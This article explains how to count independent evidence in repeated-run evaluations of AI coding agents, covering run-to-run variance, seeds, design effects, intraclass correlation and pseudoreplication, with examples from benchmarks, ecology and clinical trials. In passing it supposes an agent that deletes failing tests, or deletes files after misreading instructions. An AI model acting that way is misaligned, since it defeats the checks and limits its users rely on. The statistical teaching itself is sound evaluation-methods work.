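# Counting independent evidence in small, repeated-run evaluations of AI coding agents

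## What a run measures and what an evaluation claims

A coding agent is a language model with tools for working on software. It reads files, edits code, runs commands and tests, and chooses each step based on the result of the last. Researchers evaluate such agents by giving them programming problems and grading the resulting code. The same agent may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, so evaluators repeat the attempt and report the share that succeed, such as 20 out of 50. In a small study, all 50 attempts may use one model, one prompt and one repository (a project's code and its change history). The share then estimates how often the agent succeeds in that one setup. Whether it is also evidence about other problems, other repositories or everyday use depends mainly on how many different setups the evaluator sampled.

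### The parts of an evaluation

A task is one problem together with the state of its repository, the instructions and the grading rule. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes a task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, as a folder with an instruction, a container (a sealed software environment) and a test script. SWE-bench Verified, another widely used benchmark, takes its tasks from issues filed against popular Python projects. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a solution to one of these tasks passes only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others.

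The harness is the program around the model, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, that supplies the model's context and tools and decides when it stops. The same model can score differently in different harnesses, which is why Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for pairs of model and harness. Anthropic uses "evaluation harness" for something else, the infrastructure that launches the attempts, grades them and adds up the results.

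A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from a fresh start to a graded result. Anthropic calls this a "trial". A configuration is everything that stays fixed across repeated runs: model, harness, prompt, task, repository and settings. The per-configuration rate is the long-run share of a configuration's runs that end in a given outcome. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another.

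A run's result depends on more fixed conditions than most write-ups report. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of each task's processor and memory allowance to no cap. Success rose by 6 percentage points from the tightest setting to the loosest. Part of the gain came from fewer crashes, as infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%. But between three times the allowance and no cap, errors fell by only 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4, because the agents could install large packages and run memory-hungry tests. On one statistics task, some models began by installing the usual Python data libraries, and under a tight limit the container ran out of memory before the agent had written any of its solution.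 Two laboratories that report the same model, harness and task may therefore have measured different configurations if their resource limits differed.

### Why runs differ when nothing changes

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every candidate token, and the software running the model draws one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high-scoring tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the top-scoring token, yet evaluators still see differences between repeated runs.

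The same prompt can get slightly different scores on different runs because a server processes it together with other people's requests, and the size of that batch changes with traffic. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the software may add numbers in a different order for a different batch size. Because computers round intermediate results, a different order can change the last digit. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) adds that when two candidates have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last bit can change which one ranks first. The usual explanation cites only rounding and the many additions that graphics processors do at once. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* calls this explanation incomplete, since repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data on one such processor gives exactly the same bits every time.

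It is easy to get different outputs from the same prompt. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a test of one serving program in which 50 trials of a single prompt gave three or four distinct outputs in normal mode, depending on which component did the computing. A deterministic mode reduced this to one.

A small difference between two runs might only reword a sentence in a chatbot's answer, but an agent acts on its own earlier output, so the difference can grow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on a task from Django, a Python web framework. The first 93 tokens were the same. Then one run continued with a plan to search for a particular class, and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first run searched inside a single file,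 put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed. With another model in the same harness, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0 moved the median position of the first difference between two runs from token 5 to token 56.

Tools and networks also add variation. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because response times depend on traffic, though they had not measured the effect formally. All of this is run-to-run variance, meaning variation among runs of the same configuration, and the right way to measure it is to repeat the run.

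### Two meanings of "seed"

Evaluation reports use the word "seed" for two unrelated things, and the confusion matters when a reader tries to count evidence.

A random seed is the number that starts a random generator. In its *Advanced usage* documentation, OpenAI tells developers who want "(mostly) deterministic" outputs to set the seed to any integer and reuse it. Microsoft warns in its documentation that responses can still vary when the seed and the server's reported configuration both match, and that requests allowing longer outputs generally vary more. A fixed seed is therefore a weak guarantee of repeatability for a coding agent, which makes many calls in a row. Running the same task with a new seed adds another run but does not add another task.

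A seed scenario is a starting situation or text used to build test cases. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic first released for testing model behaviour in conversation, works from a library of them. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes how an auditor model takes a paragraph of instructions, invents a user, drafts a system prompt and holds a conversation with the model under test. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), each tested model went through 181 seed scenarios with each of two auditor models, which produced 362 transcripts. Three judge models then scored every transcript, so each tested model received 1,086 scores from 181 distinct starting situations.

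"We ran 50 seeds" can mean 50 attempts at one problem or 50 different situations, and these support very different claims. A seed scenario is part of the configuration, so changing it changes the configuration.

### Four questions for fifty runs

Suppose a team runs one model 50 times with the same prompt on the same bug in one repository, and 20 runs succeed. The observed success rate is 40%. The precision of that figure depends on the estimand, which is the quantity the evaluation is meant to estimate, and there are at least four candidates.

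The team may want to know the success rate in this configuration, meaning how often this agent, with this prompt, would fix this bug in this repository over an unlimited number of runs. The 50 runs are direct evidence of that rate. If they are independent, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, and a rough 95% interval extends from 26% to 54%. Another 150 runs would halve the standard error. But if the team launched every run in the same busy hour, the runs share that hour's server conditions, and the rate applies only to a configuration that includes them.

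The team may instead care about the average over a fixed list of tasks, such as ten named bugs that it must fix before a release. This is the plain average of ten per-configuration rates, and the team has measured only one of them. Even if the rate on that bug is exactly 40%, the other nine could all be 0% or all 100%, so the average could be anything from 4% to 94%, and more runs on the first bug cannot narrow that range.

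A research paper usually makes a broader claim about a population rate, which is the average of per-configuration rates over a defined population of configurations, such as all bug reports in actively maintained Python projects. If the team had drawn its one bug at random from that population, 40% would be an unbiased estimate of the population rate, but it would have no usable margin of error. Fifty runs on a bug with a 40% success rate would look the same whether every bug had that rate or the rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of total variance that lies between configurations, differs between these two cases, but it can't be estimated from one configuration. In practice the problem is worse, because people tend to pick a test task that is convenient or interesting rather than choosing one at random.

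The success rate in real use depends on how often each kind of situation comes up for the agent's users, and a list of realistic tasks need not reproduce those frequencies. Anthropic advises developers to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. This is good advice for finding faults, but tasks chosen because an agent failed on them are hardly typical, so there is no reason to expect the average over them to match the success rate among users. *Petri 2.0* similarly warns that the absolute size of its scores depends on how many scenarios in its library could bring out a given behaviour, a frequency Anthropic calls "largely arbitrary".

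The 50 runs measure the agent's performance in this configuration. As evidence about its average performance over a population of tasks, they count as one observation, measured fairly well. Treating them as 50 independent observations is what statisticians call pseudoreplication.

A one-task design can still be reasonable. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports 52 runs per pairing on a single task and measures the delivered work on a continuous scale instead of pass or fail. It can therefore describe the spread of outcomes on its task far better than ten runs could. But for a claim about coding in general, it has evidence from only one task, compared with 500 in the other study.

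### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) formally distinguish a fixed list of questions from a population of questions in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February as NIST AI 800-3. They define benchmark accuracy as performance on the particular questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to those. A percentage on a leaderboard could refer to either.

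NIST's *New Report*, the institute's own summary, compares benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The two estimates are about the same, but the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the choice of these questions from a larger pool. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, which is a problem for leaderboards.

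The extra width comes from differences in difficulty between tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, drawn at random from a large population in which the agent succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks and 50% on the rest. If the benchmark has 50 of each, the average is 70%. With one run per task, the textbook formula (the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of their number) gives a standard error of 4.6 points. That is correct for the population but too large for the fixed list of 100 tasks, where the gap between easy and hard tasks cannot cause sampling error. The correct figure for the list is 4.1. With ten runs per task, the standard error drops to 1.3 points for the list but only to 2.4 for the population, and no number of additional runs can bring the population figure below 2. NIST reports a corresponding pattern on real data. Simple averages gave intervals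 that were wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy. For generalized accuracy the intervals were valid, and extra trials per question could narrow them.

NIST AI 800-3 also makes a case for generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs), which other sciences use routinely and AI evaluators seldom do. In its simplest form such a model describes the chance *p* that a language model *j* answers question *i* correctly as

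log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ

where *a*ⱼ is the language model's ability and *b*ᵢ is the easiness of the question. The analyst treats the *b* values as draws from a bell curve and estimates its width from the data. A wide curve means that questions differ a great deal, and so that a fresh set of questions might give a noticeably different score. Tidyverse, a family of packages for the statistical language R, likewise lists mixed models among the methods for evaluations that repeat the same sample.

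Keller and colleagues tested the approach on 22 frontier language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from the simpler methods, and its intervals were the narrowest. It also estimated the difficulty of every question. Chemistry questions were harder for these models than physics or biology questions, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

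A set of models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies", two parts of BIG-Bench Hard. The first consists of word problems about small tables, and the second requires judging whether an argument is valid. Compared with the fallacies, the penguin problems differed more from each other, and the models were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same problem. So despite the similar average scores, an evaluator who wants a firmer estimate of generalized accuracy gains relatively more from new questions on the penguin problems and relatively more from repeated attempts on the fallacies.

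The narrower intervals depend on more assumptions than an average needs, though NIST notes that the mixed model also provides some ways to check them. The analyst must also stipulate the population of "similar questions". If the benchmark's developers chose questions for difficulty or convenience, generalized accuracy refers to the larger set that choosing questions that way would produce. These were also question-and-answer benchmarks, where adding an item takes little work compared with building a working repository with tests. The method still applies to coding agents if the evaluation has several tasks. If the model were fitted to the 50 runs on one bug, there would be only one *b*, and the analyst could not estimate the width of the curve.

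## Why repeated runs of one configuration stop adding evidence

In the 100-task example above, no amount of repetition could bring the standard error for the population below 2 points. Every evaluation that repeats its configurations has a minimum standard error like this, which depends on how many configurations there are and how much they differ.

### The variance of an average

Suppose an evaluator draws *N* configurations at random from a population and runs each one *R* times. Each run of configuration *i* scores 1 with probability *p*ᵢ, the per-configuration rate, and 0 otherwise. Across the population, these rates have mean *μ*, the population rate, and variance *B*, the between-configuration variance. A single run of configuration *i* has variance *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), and the average of this variance over the population is *W*, the run-to-run variance.

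The share of successes in one configuration can miss *μ* because the draw produced an unusually easy or hard configuration, which contributes *B*. It can also miss because *R* runs measure *p*ᵢ imperfectly. That contributes *W*/*R*, since averaging *R* independent results divides their variance by *R*. The two errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and averaging over *N* independent draws divides the sum by *N*:

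variance of the average = (*B* + *W* / *R*) / *N*

More runs shrink only *W*/*R*, so reducing the contribution of *B* requires a larger *N*. In the 100-task example, *B* is 0.04 and *W* is 0.17, so even with unlimited runs the variance is still 0.04/100, which is a standard error of 2 points.

Miller (2024) derives the same result for question-and-answer tests in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. In one example, the success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so *B* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. Asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third. Asking four times cuts it by half, and asking six times cuts it by five ninths. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

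Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 as an easier way to eliminate *W*. Suppose the model's chance of answering each true/false question correctly is again spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature 0 the model always gives its likelier answer, so it always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong. *W* falls to zero, but *B* triples from 1/12 to 1/4. With one answer per question, the score is exactly as precise as before, but repeats can no longer improve it.

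The formula also assumes that runs are independent. If the runs of a configuration share an error, for example through a cached response, increasing *R* doesn't reduce that error either.

### Design effect and effective sample size

For a pass-or-fail outcome, *B* and *W* add up to *μ*(1 − *μ*) however the rates are spread, because *W* is the average of *p* − *p*² and the average of *p*² is *μ*² + *B*. The familiar formula that treats all *NR* runs as independent therefore uses the right total variance, but it divides all of it by *NR* when only *W* should be.

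The size of the mistake depends on the intraclass correlation, ICC = *B* / (*B* + *W*). It is 0 if every configuration has the same rate and 1 if each configuration either always passes or always fails. Substituting it into the variance formula gives

variance of the average = [(*B* + *W*) / *NR*] × [1 + (*R* − 1) × ICC]

The part in the first pair of brackets is the variance of *NR* independent runs. The part in the second is the design effect, a term the statistician Leslie Kish introduced in his 1965 book *Survey Sampling*. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

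effective sample size = *NR* / [1 + (*R* − 1) × ICC]

As *R* grows, this approaches *N* / ICC and never passes it.

Suppose a team can afford 50 runs, the population rate is 30% and the ICC is 0.74. That ICC is close to the median that Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured for language models on programming problems. The team can spread its runs in several ways:

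| Configurations × runs | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error | Effective size with unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 50 | 37.3 | 1.34 | 40 points | 1.35 |
| 5 × 10 | 7.7 | 6.5 | 18 points | 6.8 |
| 10 × 5 | 4.0 | 12.6 | 13 points | 13.5 |
| 50 × 1 | 1 | 50 | 6.5 points | 67.6 |

The formula for independent runs gives 6.5 points for all four designs, but this is too small by a factor of six for 50 runs of one configuration. The last column shows how little the team would gain by running the same configurations forever. Zhou and colleagues express this limit as a ceiling, the largest factor by which repetition can reduce the variance of a one-run-per-problem score. The ceiling is 1 + *W*/*B*, or 1/ICC. For their median model it was 1.34, so unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by 14%.

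An example from outside coding agents, in Lee's *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), illustrates the arithmetic. Lee trained a classifier 50 times on each of eight supply-chain prediction tasks, using a new random seed each time, and measured how much less often the classifier's set of candidate answers contained the right one after the onset of COVID-19. The average drop ranged from 0.1 points on one task to 77 on another, and the ICC was 0.675. The design effect is therefore 1 + 49 × 0.675, or about 34.1, which gives the 400 results an effective sample size of 11.7. With eight tasks, the effective sample size cannot exceed 8/0.675, or about 11.9, however many seeds are used, so more seeds would have added almost nothing. The ICC estimate is imprecise because it is based on only eight tasks. Its 95% interval runs from 0.47 to 0.90, which corresponds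 to effective sample sizes from about 17 down to 9.

The effective sample size of 11.7 is larger than the number of tasks because it is measured in single runs, each on a fresh task, and a single run is a noisier measurement of a task than an average of 50. Lee still had only eight tasks, so when Lee tested whether a property of the classifier predicted the size of the drop on them, the sample size was eight, not 11.7 or 400.

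The same limit applies to medical trials that assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment instead of individual patients. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) discusses a planned trial of support workers who encourage breastfeeding, in a region with 40 midwifery teams, 20 for each arm. Randomising individual women would have required 385 per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50%. When whole teams are randomised, the number of teams per arm must exceed 385 × ICC. At an ICC of 0.005 the product is about 2, and 20 teams with 22 women each are enough. At 0.07 it is 27, so 20 teams are too few, however many women each includes. The smallest rise the trial could then detect with the same power is 12 percentage points.

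An ICC of 0.07 is high for such trials. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10 for teaching programmes and clinical sites. The design effect is 1.95 with groups of 20 and an ICC of 0.05, but 15 with 20 runs per task and an ICC of 0.74. An evaluator would then need more than 285 tasks per agent to detect the same rise from 40% to 50% between two coding agents, each tested on its own random set of tasks.

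Repeated grading, like repeated running, can add only a limited amount of evidence. If a judge model misreads a transcript once, it will probably misread it again. In an experiment in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated each item of a benchmark ten times. The ICC ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across models and prompts, so the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

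### One configuration

With *N* = 1, the variance of the average is *B* + *W*/*R*, and the runs provide no estimate of *B*. The usual estimate starts by summing the squared distances between the configurations' averages and the overall average and dividing by *N* − 1, which for one configuration is zero divided by zero. A standard error calculated from 50 runs of one configuration therefore applies only to that configuration, unless *B* is assumed to be 0.

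The evaluator could borrow an ICC from another study, but the conclusion would then depend almost entirely on that number. If the observed rate is 40% and the borrowed ICC is 0.74, the standard error is 42 points, and the usual 95% interval extends past both 0% and 100%. Even an ICC of 0.1 gives a standard error of 17 points. The ICC has to be as low as 0.01 for the standard error to fall to 8.5 points, close to the 7 points that the 50 runs give for their own configuration.

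An evaluator who drew the configuration at random can bound the population rate without assuming anything about how the rates are spread. Suppose the evaluator knows that the configuration's success rate is exactly 0.4. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that can't be negative is at least *k* times its average with probability at most 1/*k*. Success rates can't be negative, so at most one configuration in 20 can have a rate of 20 times the population rate or more. If the population rate were below 0.02, then 0.4 would be more than 20 times as large, and a random draw would produce a rate that high at most 5% of the time. The same argument applies to the failure rate of 0.6. If the population's failure rate were below 0.03, meaning a success rate above 0.97, a random draw would produce a failure rate that high at most 5% of the time. Ruling out both cases leaves a 90% interval for the population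 rate from 0.02 to 0.97.

This interval is extremely wide, but Markov's inequality can't be tightened without further assumptions. If 5% of configurations have a success rate of 0.4 and the agent always fails on the rest, the population rate is 0.02. If the agent always succeeds on the rest, it is 0.97. Both populations have a 5% chance of producing a configuration with a rate of 0.4 in a single draw, and no number of runs of that configuration would show which population it came from.

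The argument does not require knowing the 0.4 exactly. The observed share of successes also lies between 0 and 1 and also averages to the population rate over random draws, so 20 successes in 50 runs give the same interval as infinitely many runs that established the 0.4 exactly.

The argument holds only if the bug was drawn at random. If a developer picks a bug because the agent fixes it in only some runs, that bug may be one of very few like it, and even the interval from 0.02 to 0.97 is unjustified. The evaluator would have to use knowledge of the bug and the population to argue that the bug is typical, and the 50 runs don't help with that argument.

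### Runs within tasks within repositories

So far we have treated the configurations as independent draws. But coding evaluations often take several tasks from one repository because it is convenient, and those tasks share a code base, dependencies and a style of testing. An agent that copes badly with one project's build system may do badly on all of that project's tasks.

Suppose the evaluator draws *G* repositories, then *M* tasks from each, and runs each task *R* times. Let *A* be the variance among the average rates of repositories, and let *B* now stand for the variance among tasks within one repository. Applying the earlier reasoning once for the runs within a task and again for the tasks within a repository gives

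variance of the average = *A* / *G* + *B* / (*GM*) + *W* / (*GMR*)

Adding runs reduces only the contribution of *W*. Adding tasks from the same repositories reduces the contributions of *B* and *W* but does not change *A*/*G*. Only adding repositories reduces all three contributions.

For illustration, we can keep the rate at 30% and split the total variance into 20% between repositories, 54% between tasks within a repository and 26% between runs. Fifty runs on 50 tasks from 50 repositories again give a standard error of 6.5 points. Five tasks from each of ten repositories give 8.7 points. But 50 different tasks from a single repository give 21 points, and even thousands of tasks from that repository would leave 20. An evaluator who counted those 50 tasks as independent would report a standard error of 6.5 points.

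The split in this example is invented, but the same problem occurs in other kinds of test. Miller found that the usual standard error was a third of the correct one on a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. We can't measure how large *A* is for coding agents with an evaluation confined to one repository.

### How many repeats to buy

If the evaluator has a fixed number of runs and adding tasks takes no extra resources, the best plan for estimating a population rate is one run on each of as many tasks as possible. The total number of runs fixes *W*/(*NR*), so only *B*/*N* can be reduced. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, compare two ways to spend 400 runs when *B* is five times *W*. Four runs on each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 runs on each of ten. A ratio of five means an ICC of 0.83, which is higher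 than any they measured on their two benchmarks of research and assistant questions, but at 0.304, the lowest ICC they measured, the standard error is still 61% lower. The same paper gives a formula that treats all runs as independent, which would produce the same standard error for both plans.

Tasks for coding agents are seldom free. Someone has to find a suitable problem, build its environment, write tests and check that the tests accept correct solutions. Let a new task cost *c* and a run cost *r*. With *N* tasks and *R* runs of each, the evaluator spends *N*(*c* + *rR*). For a fixed budget, *N* is proportional to 1/(*c* + *rR*), so minimising the variance means minimising

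(*B* + *W* / *R*) × (*c* + *rR*)

Multiplied out, this has two terms that depend on *R*: *BrR*, which grows with it, and *Wc*/*R*, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of repeats is

*R*\* = √[(*W* / *B*) × (*c* / *r*)]

Repeats are worth more when runs vary a lot, when configurations are alike, and when tasks are expensive compared with runs. At an ICC of 0.74, *W*/*B* is about 0.35 and *R*\* is about 0.59 × √(*c*/*r*). The best number of runs per task is then about six if a new task costs as much as 100 runs, and about two if it costs as much as ten. Since runs come in whole numbers, a second run of each task is worthwhile only when a task costs more than about 5.7 times as much as a run.

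Using slightly more or fewer runs per task than the optimum does little harm. Suppose a task costs $200 to build, a run costs $2, and the budget is about $10,600. The team could afford 50 tasks with six runs each, for a standard error of 5.7 points at a rate of 30%. With one run each, it could afford 52 tasks and the standard error would be 6.4 points. With 20 runs each, it could afford 44 tasks and the standard error would be 6.0 points. Zhou and colleagues, who derive the formula for code benchmarks, also find in their data that precision changes little near the optimum. They used five runs per problem, which is optimal if a problem costs between 73 and 88 times as much as generating an answer. If problems were ten times more expensive than that, using five runs would widen the interval by only 1.3%, and if they were ten times cheaper, by 9%.

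The formula behind the flat curve assumes that the saved money is spent on more tasks, so the curve doesn't justify putting all the runs on one task. Spending $10,600 to run a single task 5,200 times would still leave a standard error of 39 points.

### When repeats are worth making

Repeats are worth making when the evaluator only wants to know about one fixed configuration, or a fixed list of them. *B* then drops out of the error because the evaluator isn't generalising to other tasks. The remaining term, *W*/(*NR*), approaches zero as *R* grows. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that this view is right only in special cases, such as a driving theory test whose questions are public or an important open problem that someone wants solved. The team with ten bugs to fix before a release is in the same position.

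The same data can give very different uncertainties for a fixed list of tasks and for the wider population of tasks. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks four times each in two separate sessions, succeeding in 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 of 512 in the other. It failed 83 tasks in all eight runs and solved ten in all eight, so only 35 tasks varied between runs. The solve rate on this fixed list therefore had a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.01 points, compared with 1.75 from the formula that treats all runs as independent. These figures imply an ICC of roughly 0.66. If the 128 tasks were a random sample with no grouping by repository, the standard error for the population would be about 3 points. The formula for independent runs therefore overstates the uncertainty about this list and understates the uncertainty about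 other tasks.

Estimating the variance components also requires a few repeats. With one run per task, a mix of passes and failures could mean that tasks differ or that the result on every task is random. Two runs per task are enough to distinguish these possibilities. The estimate of *W* is then half the share of tasks on which the two runs disagree. To get *B*, the evaluator subtracts *W*/2 from the variance of the task averages, because the averages also contain some run-to-run noise. If an agent attempts 40 tasks twice, passing both times on ten, failing both times on 26 and splitting on four, *W* is 0.05, the variance of the task averages is 0.19, *B* is about 0.165, and the ICC is about 0.77. The 80 runs therefore provide about as much evidence as 45 independent ones.

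Estimates like this are rough, and more runs don't help much, because the number of tasks also limits their precision. Zhou and colleagues estimated the ICC from two or three runs on half of their 99 problems and compared it with the ICC on the other half. The average error was about 0.1. Using all five runs on both halves reduced it only to 0.08.

Repeats can also show that an estimate is more precise than the evaluator could otherwise claim. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If all five runs of each task would agree, one run per task gives the exact average over all 4,400 runs, but an evaluator who sees only one run per task can't know whether they would. Their method runs every task once and a random 220 of them a second time, then uses the number of disagreements to bound the error in the average.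 For 15 of 16 model configurations with recorded results on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, this gave narrower 95% intervals on average than 1,100 runs picked at random, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The intervals are for the average over the 4,400 planned runs, so they don't include uncertainty about other tasks.

Repeated runs add more evidence when the evaluator is comparing two similar agents. If both attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can analyse the difference between their results on each task, and this difference has its own *B*, *W* and ICC. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) calculates its design effect from such differences. The same tasks tend to be hard for similar agents, so subtracting one result from the other removes much of the variance between tasks but leaves the run-to-run noise of both agents. Wang found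 that this noise was usually the larger source of error in comparisons between pairs of models. For two models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, the error from the choice of tasks was only about a sixth of the error from run-to-run variation, giving an ICC of about 0.03. Wang calculated that averaging 36 results per task would cut the standard error of the difference to about a quarter. The two sources of error would then be equal, and unlimited further runs could reduce the standard error by only another 30% or so.

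## How to count independent units

All the formulas above require *N*, the number of configurations that the evaluator drew independently from the population. The evaluator can't get *N* from a log of runs alone, because the right count depends on the claim. The term "pseudoreplication" comes from ecologists, who ran into the same problem much earlier.

### Leaves on a lake bottom

Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, imagines researchers who want to know how fast maple leaves decompose on a lake bottom at a depth of one metre. They fill eight mesh bags with leaves, leave them all at one spot for a month and measure the loss. The average is a reasonable estimate for that spot but weak evidence about the rest of the lake at that depth. Next they put eight bags at one spot at one metre and eight at one spot at ten metres, and find a statistically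 significant difference. The two spots differ, but the researchers can't conclude that the two depths do, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. To compare depths, they would have to spread the bags across several locations at each depth. The independent units would then be the locations, and the bags would only measure the loss at each one.

Pseudoreplication is the mistake of testing a claim about depths with an error estimate that reflects only the variation between bags at one spot. Placing eight bags at one spot is a sound way to study that spot, just as 50 runs on one bug are a sound way to study that bug. Hurlbert therefore attributes the mistake to combining a design with an analysis that doesn't suit it. Hurlbert reviewed 176 field experiments and found the mistake in 27% of them, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests.

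Warnings about this mistake, now called pseudoreplication, go back to 1929, according to Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018) in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?* In *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine*, Hurlbert (1993) recalls that a reviewer of the manuscript that named the mistake found nothing new in it and wanted its 90 pages cut to a letter. The mistake remained common after it was named. Lazic and colleagues examined 200 studies from 2011 to 2016 in which researchers treated a parent animal and measured its offspring. Regulators' guidelines say that the offspring of one litter are not independent samples, but 46% of the studies had pseudoreplication, 32% gave too little information to judge, and only 22% had counted correctly.

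*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) gives an example of how much the count can matter. Two rats come from a population that averages 50 on some measurement, and each rat is measured ten times. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a 95% interval from 32.9 to 40.2, which misses the true average. Using only each rat's average gives an interval from −46.3 to 119.4, which is almost useless but correctly reflects how little two rats can show about a population. An evaluation with two coding tasks and ten runs of each has the same problem.

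### Replicates and repeats

Biologists often distinguish between replicates and repeats. Vaux, Fidler and Cumming (2012), in *Replicates and repeats*, argue that replicate samples are important but can't properly test a hypothesis. They write that repeating the whole experiment independently several times is one way to show that a result is reproducible. Lazic (2019), in *Genuine replication and pseudoreplication*, gives the example of a researcher who tests a drug on many small wells of cells. If the researcher repeats the whole procedure four times to find out whether the effect is robust, the sample size is four, however many wells each repetition used.

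People use the word "replicate" in opposite senses. *Replicates and repeats* (Bell, 2016) calls separate animals "biological replicates" and repeated measurements of one sample "technical replicates". A report of "50 replicates" could therefore mean 50 tasks or 50 runs of one task. Lazic and colleagues consider even the biological/technical distinction too inconsistent to be useful. They instead distinguish the entity the conclusion is about, the entity the researcher randomly assigns to a condition, and the entity the researcher measures. In a test of whether a new instruction stops an agent from deleting failing tests, these might be coding tasks, runs and individual commands.

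An experiment on a single task can be statistically valid and still provide little evidence about other tasks. Lazic and colleagues describe a recording from one neuron in one monkey while the monkey sees 100 pictures in random order, some of happy monkeys and some of sad ones. The sample size is 100 for testing whether this neuron responds differently to the two kinds of picture, but one for testing how other monkeys would respond. Similarly, an evaluator could randomly assign 100 runs of one task to the old or the new instruction. The runs could provide strong evidence that the instruction changes the agent's behaviour on that task, but the evaluator would have tried it on only one task.

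### A procedure for counting

The count can be worked out in five steps:

1. State the claim in a sentence. "This agent fixes this bug 40% of the time" and "this agent fixes 40% of bugs in Python projects" need different counts.
2. Name the population that the claim covers. *Replications, Comparisons, Sampling and the Problem of Representativeness in Animal Cognition Research* argues that a claim should ideally specify what belongs to its population, and therefore what a valid test of it would sample from.
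3. List what the evaluator drew separately from that population, such as repositories, tasks, prompts or models.
4. List what all the runs share, such as the harness, the server, the day and the person who wrote the tasks.
5. Count at the highest level that the claim generalises over. If the claim covers other repositories, count repositories, even if each one supplied many tasks.

Anything on the list from step 4 has a count of one. For example, if the claim extends to other harnesses but every run used the same harness, the evaluator has one unit for that part of the claim.

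Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives computing students a similar rule for finding the unit: find the level at which the experimental conditions are independently redrawn. A million packets from one run of a network simulation are one unit observed a million times. The usual unit in a simulation study is the random seed, because a new seed redraws the workload. Treating the seed as the unit can mislead someone who evaluates coding agents, because a new seed redraws only the model's choice of tokens. The bug, which is the agent's workload, stays the same, so 30 seeds give 30 attempts at one bug.

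The units from step 5 are also worth checking for independence. Lazic and colleagues list three conditions for an experiment: the researcher assigns each unit to a condition independently, applies the treatment to each unit separately, and keeps the units from influencing each other. If one of these fails, the usual remedy is to count one level up, for example cages instead of rats.

### Copies, runs and actions

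The lowest level in a coding evaluation is the single action, such as a command or an edit. An agent may take 100 actions in a run, but each depends on what came before. If it misreads the instructions at the start and then deletes six files, all six deletions result from one misreading. The evaluator should reduce each run to one result, such as whether the agent deleted any file it shouldn't have. Counting actions would also give long runs too much weight. Bell describes an experiment on three mice in which five of the seven measurements came from the same mouse. The result was significant only because that mouse dominated the average.

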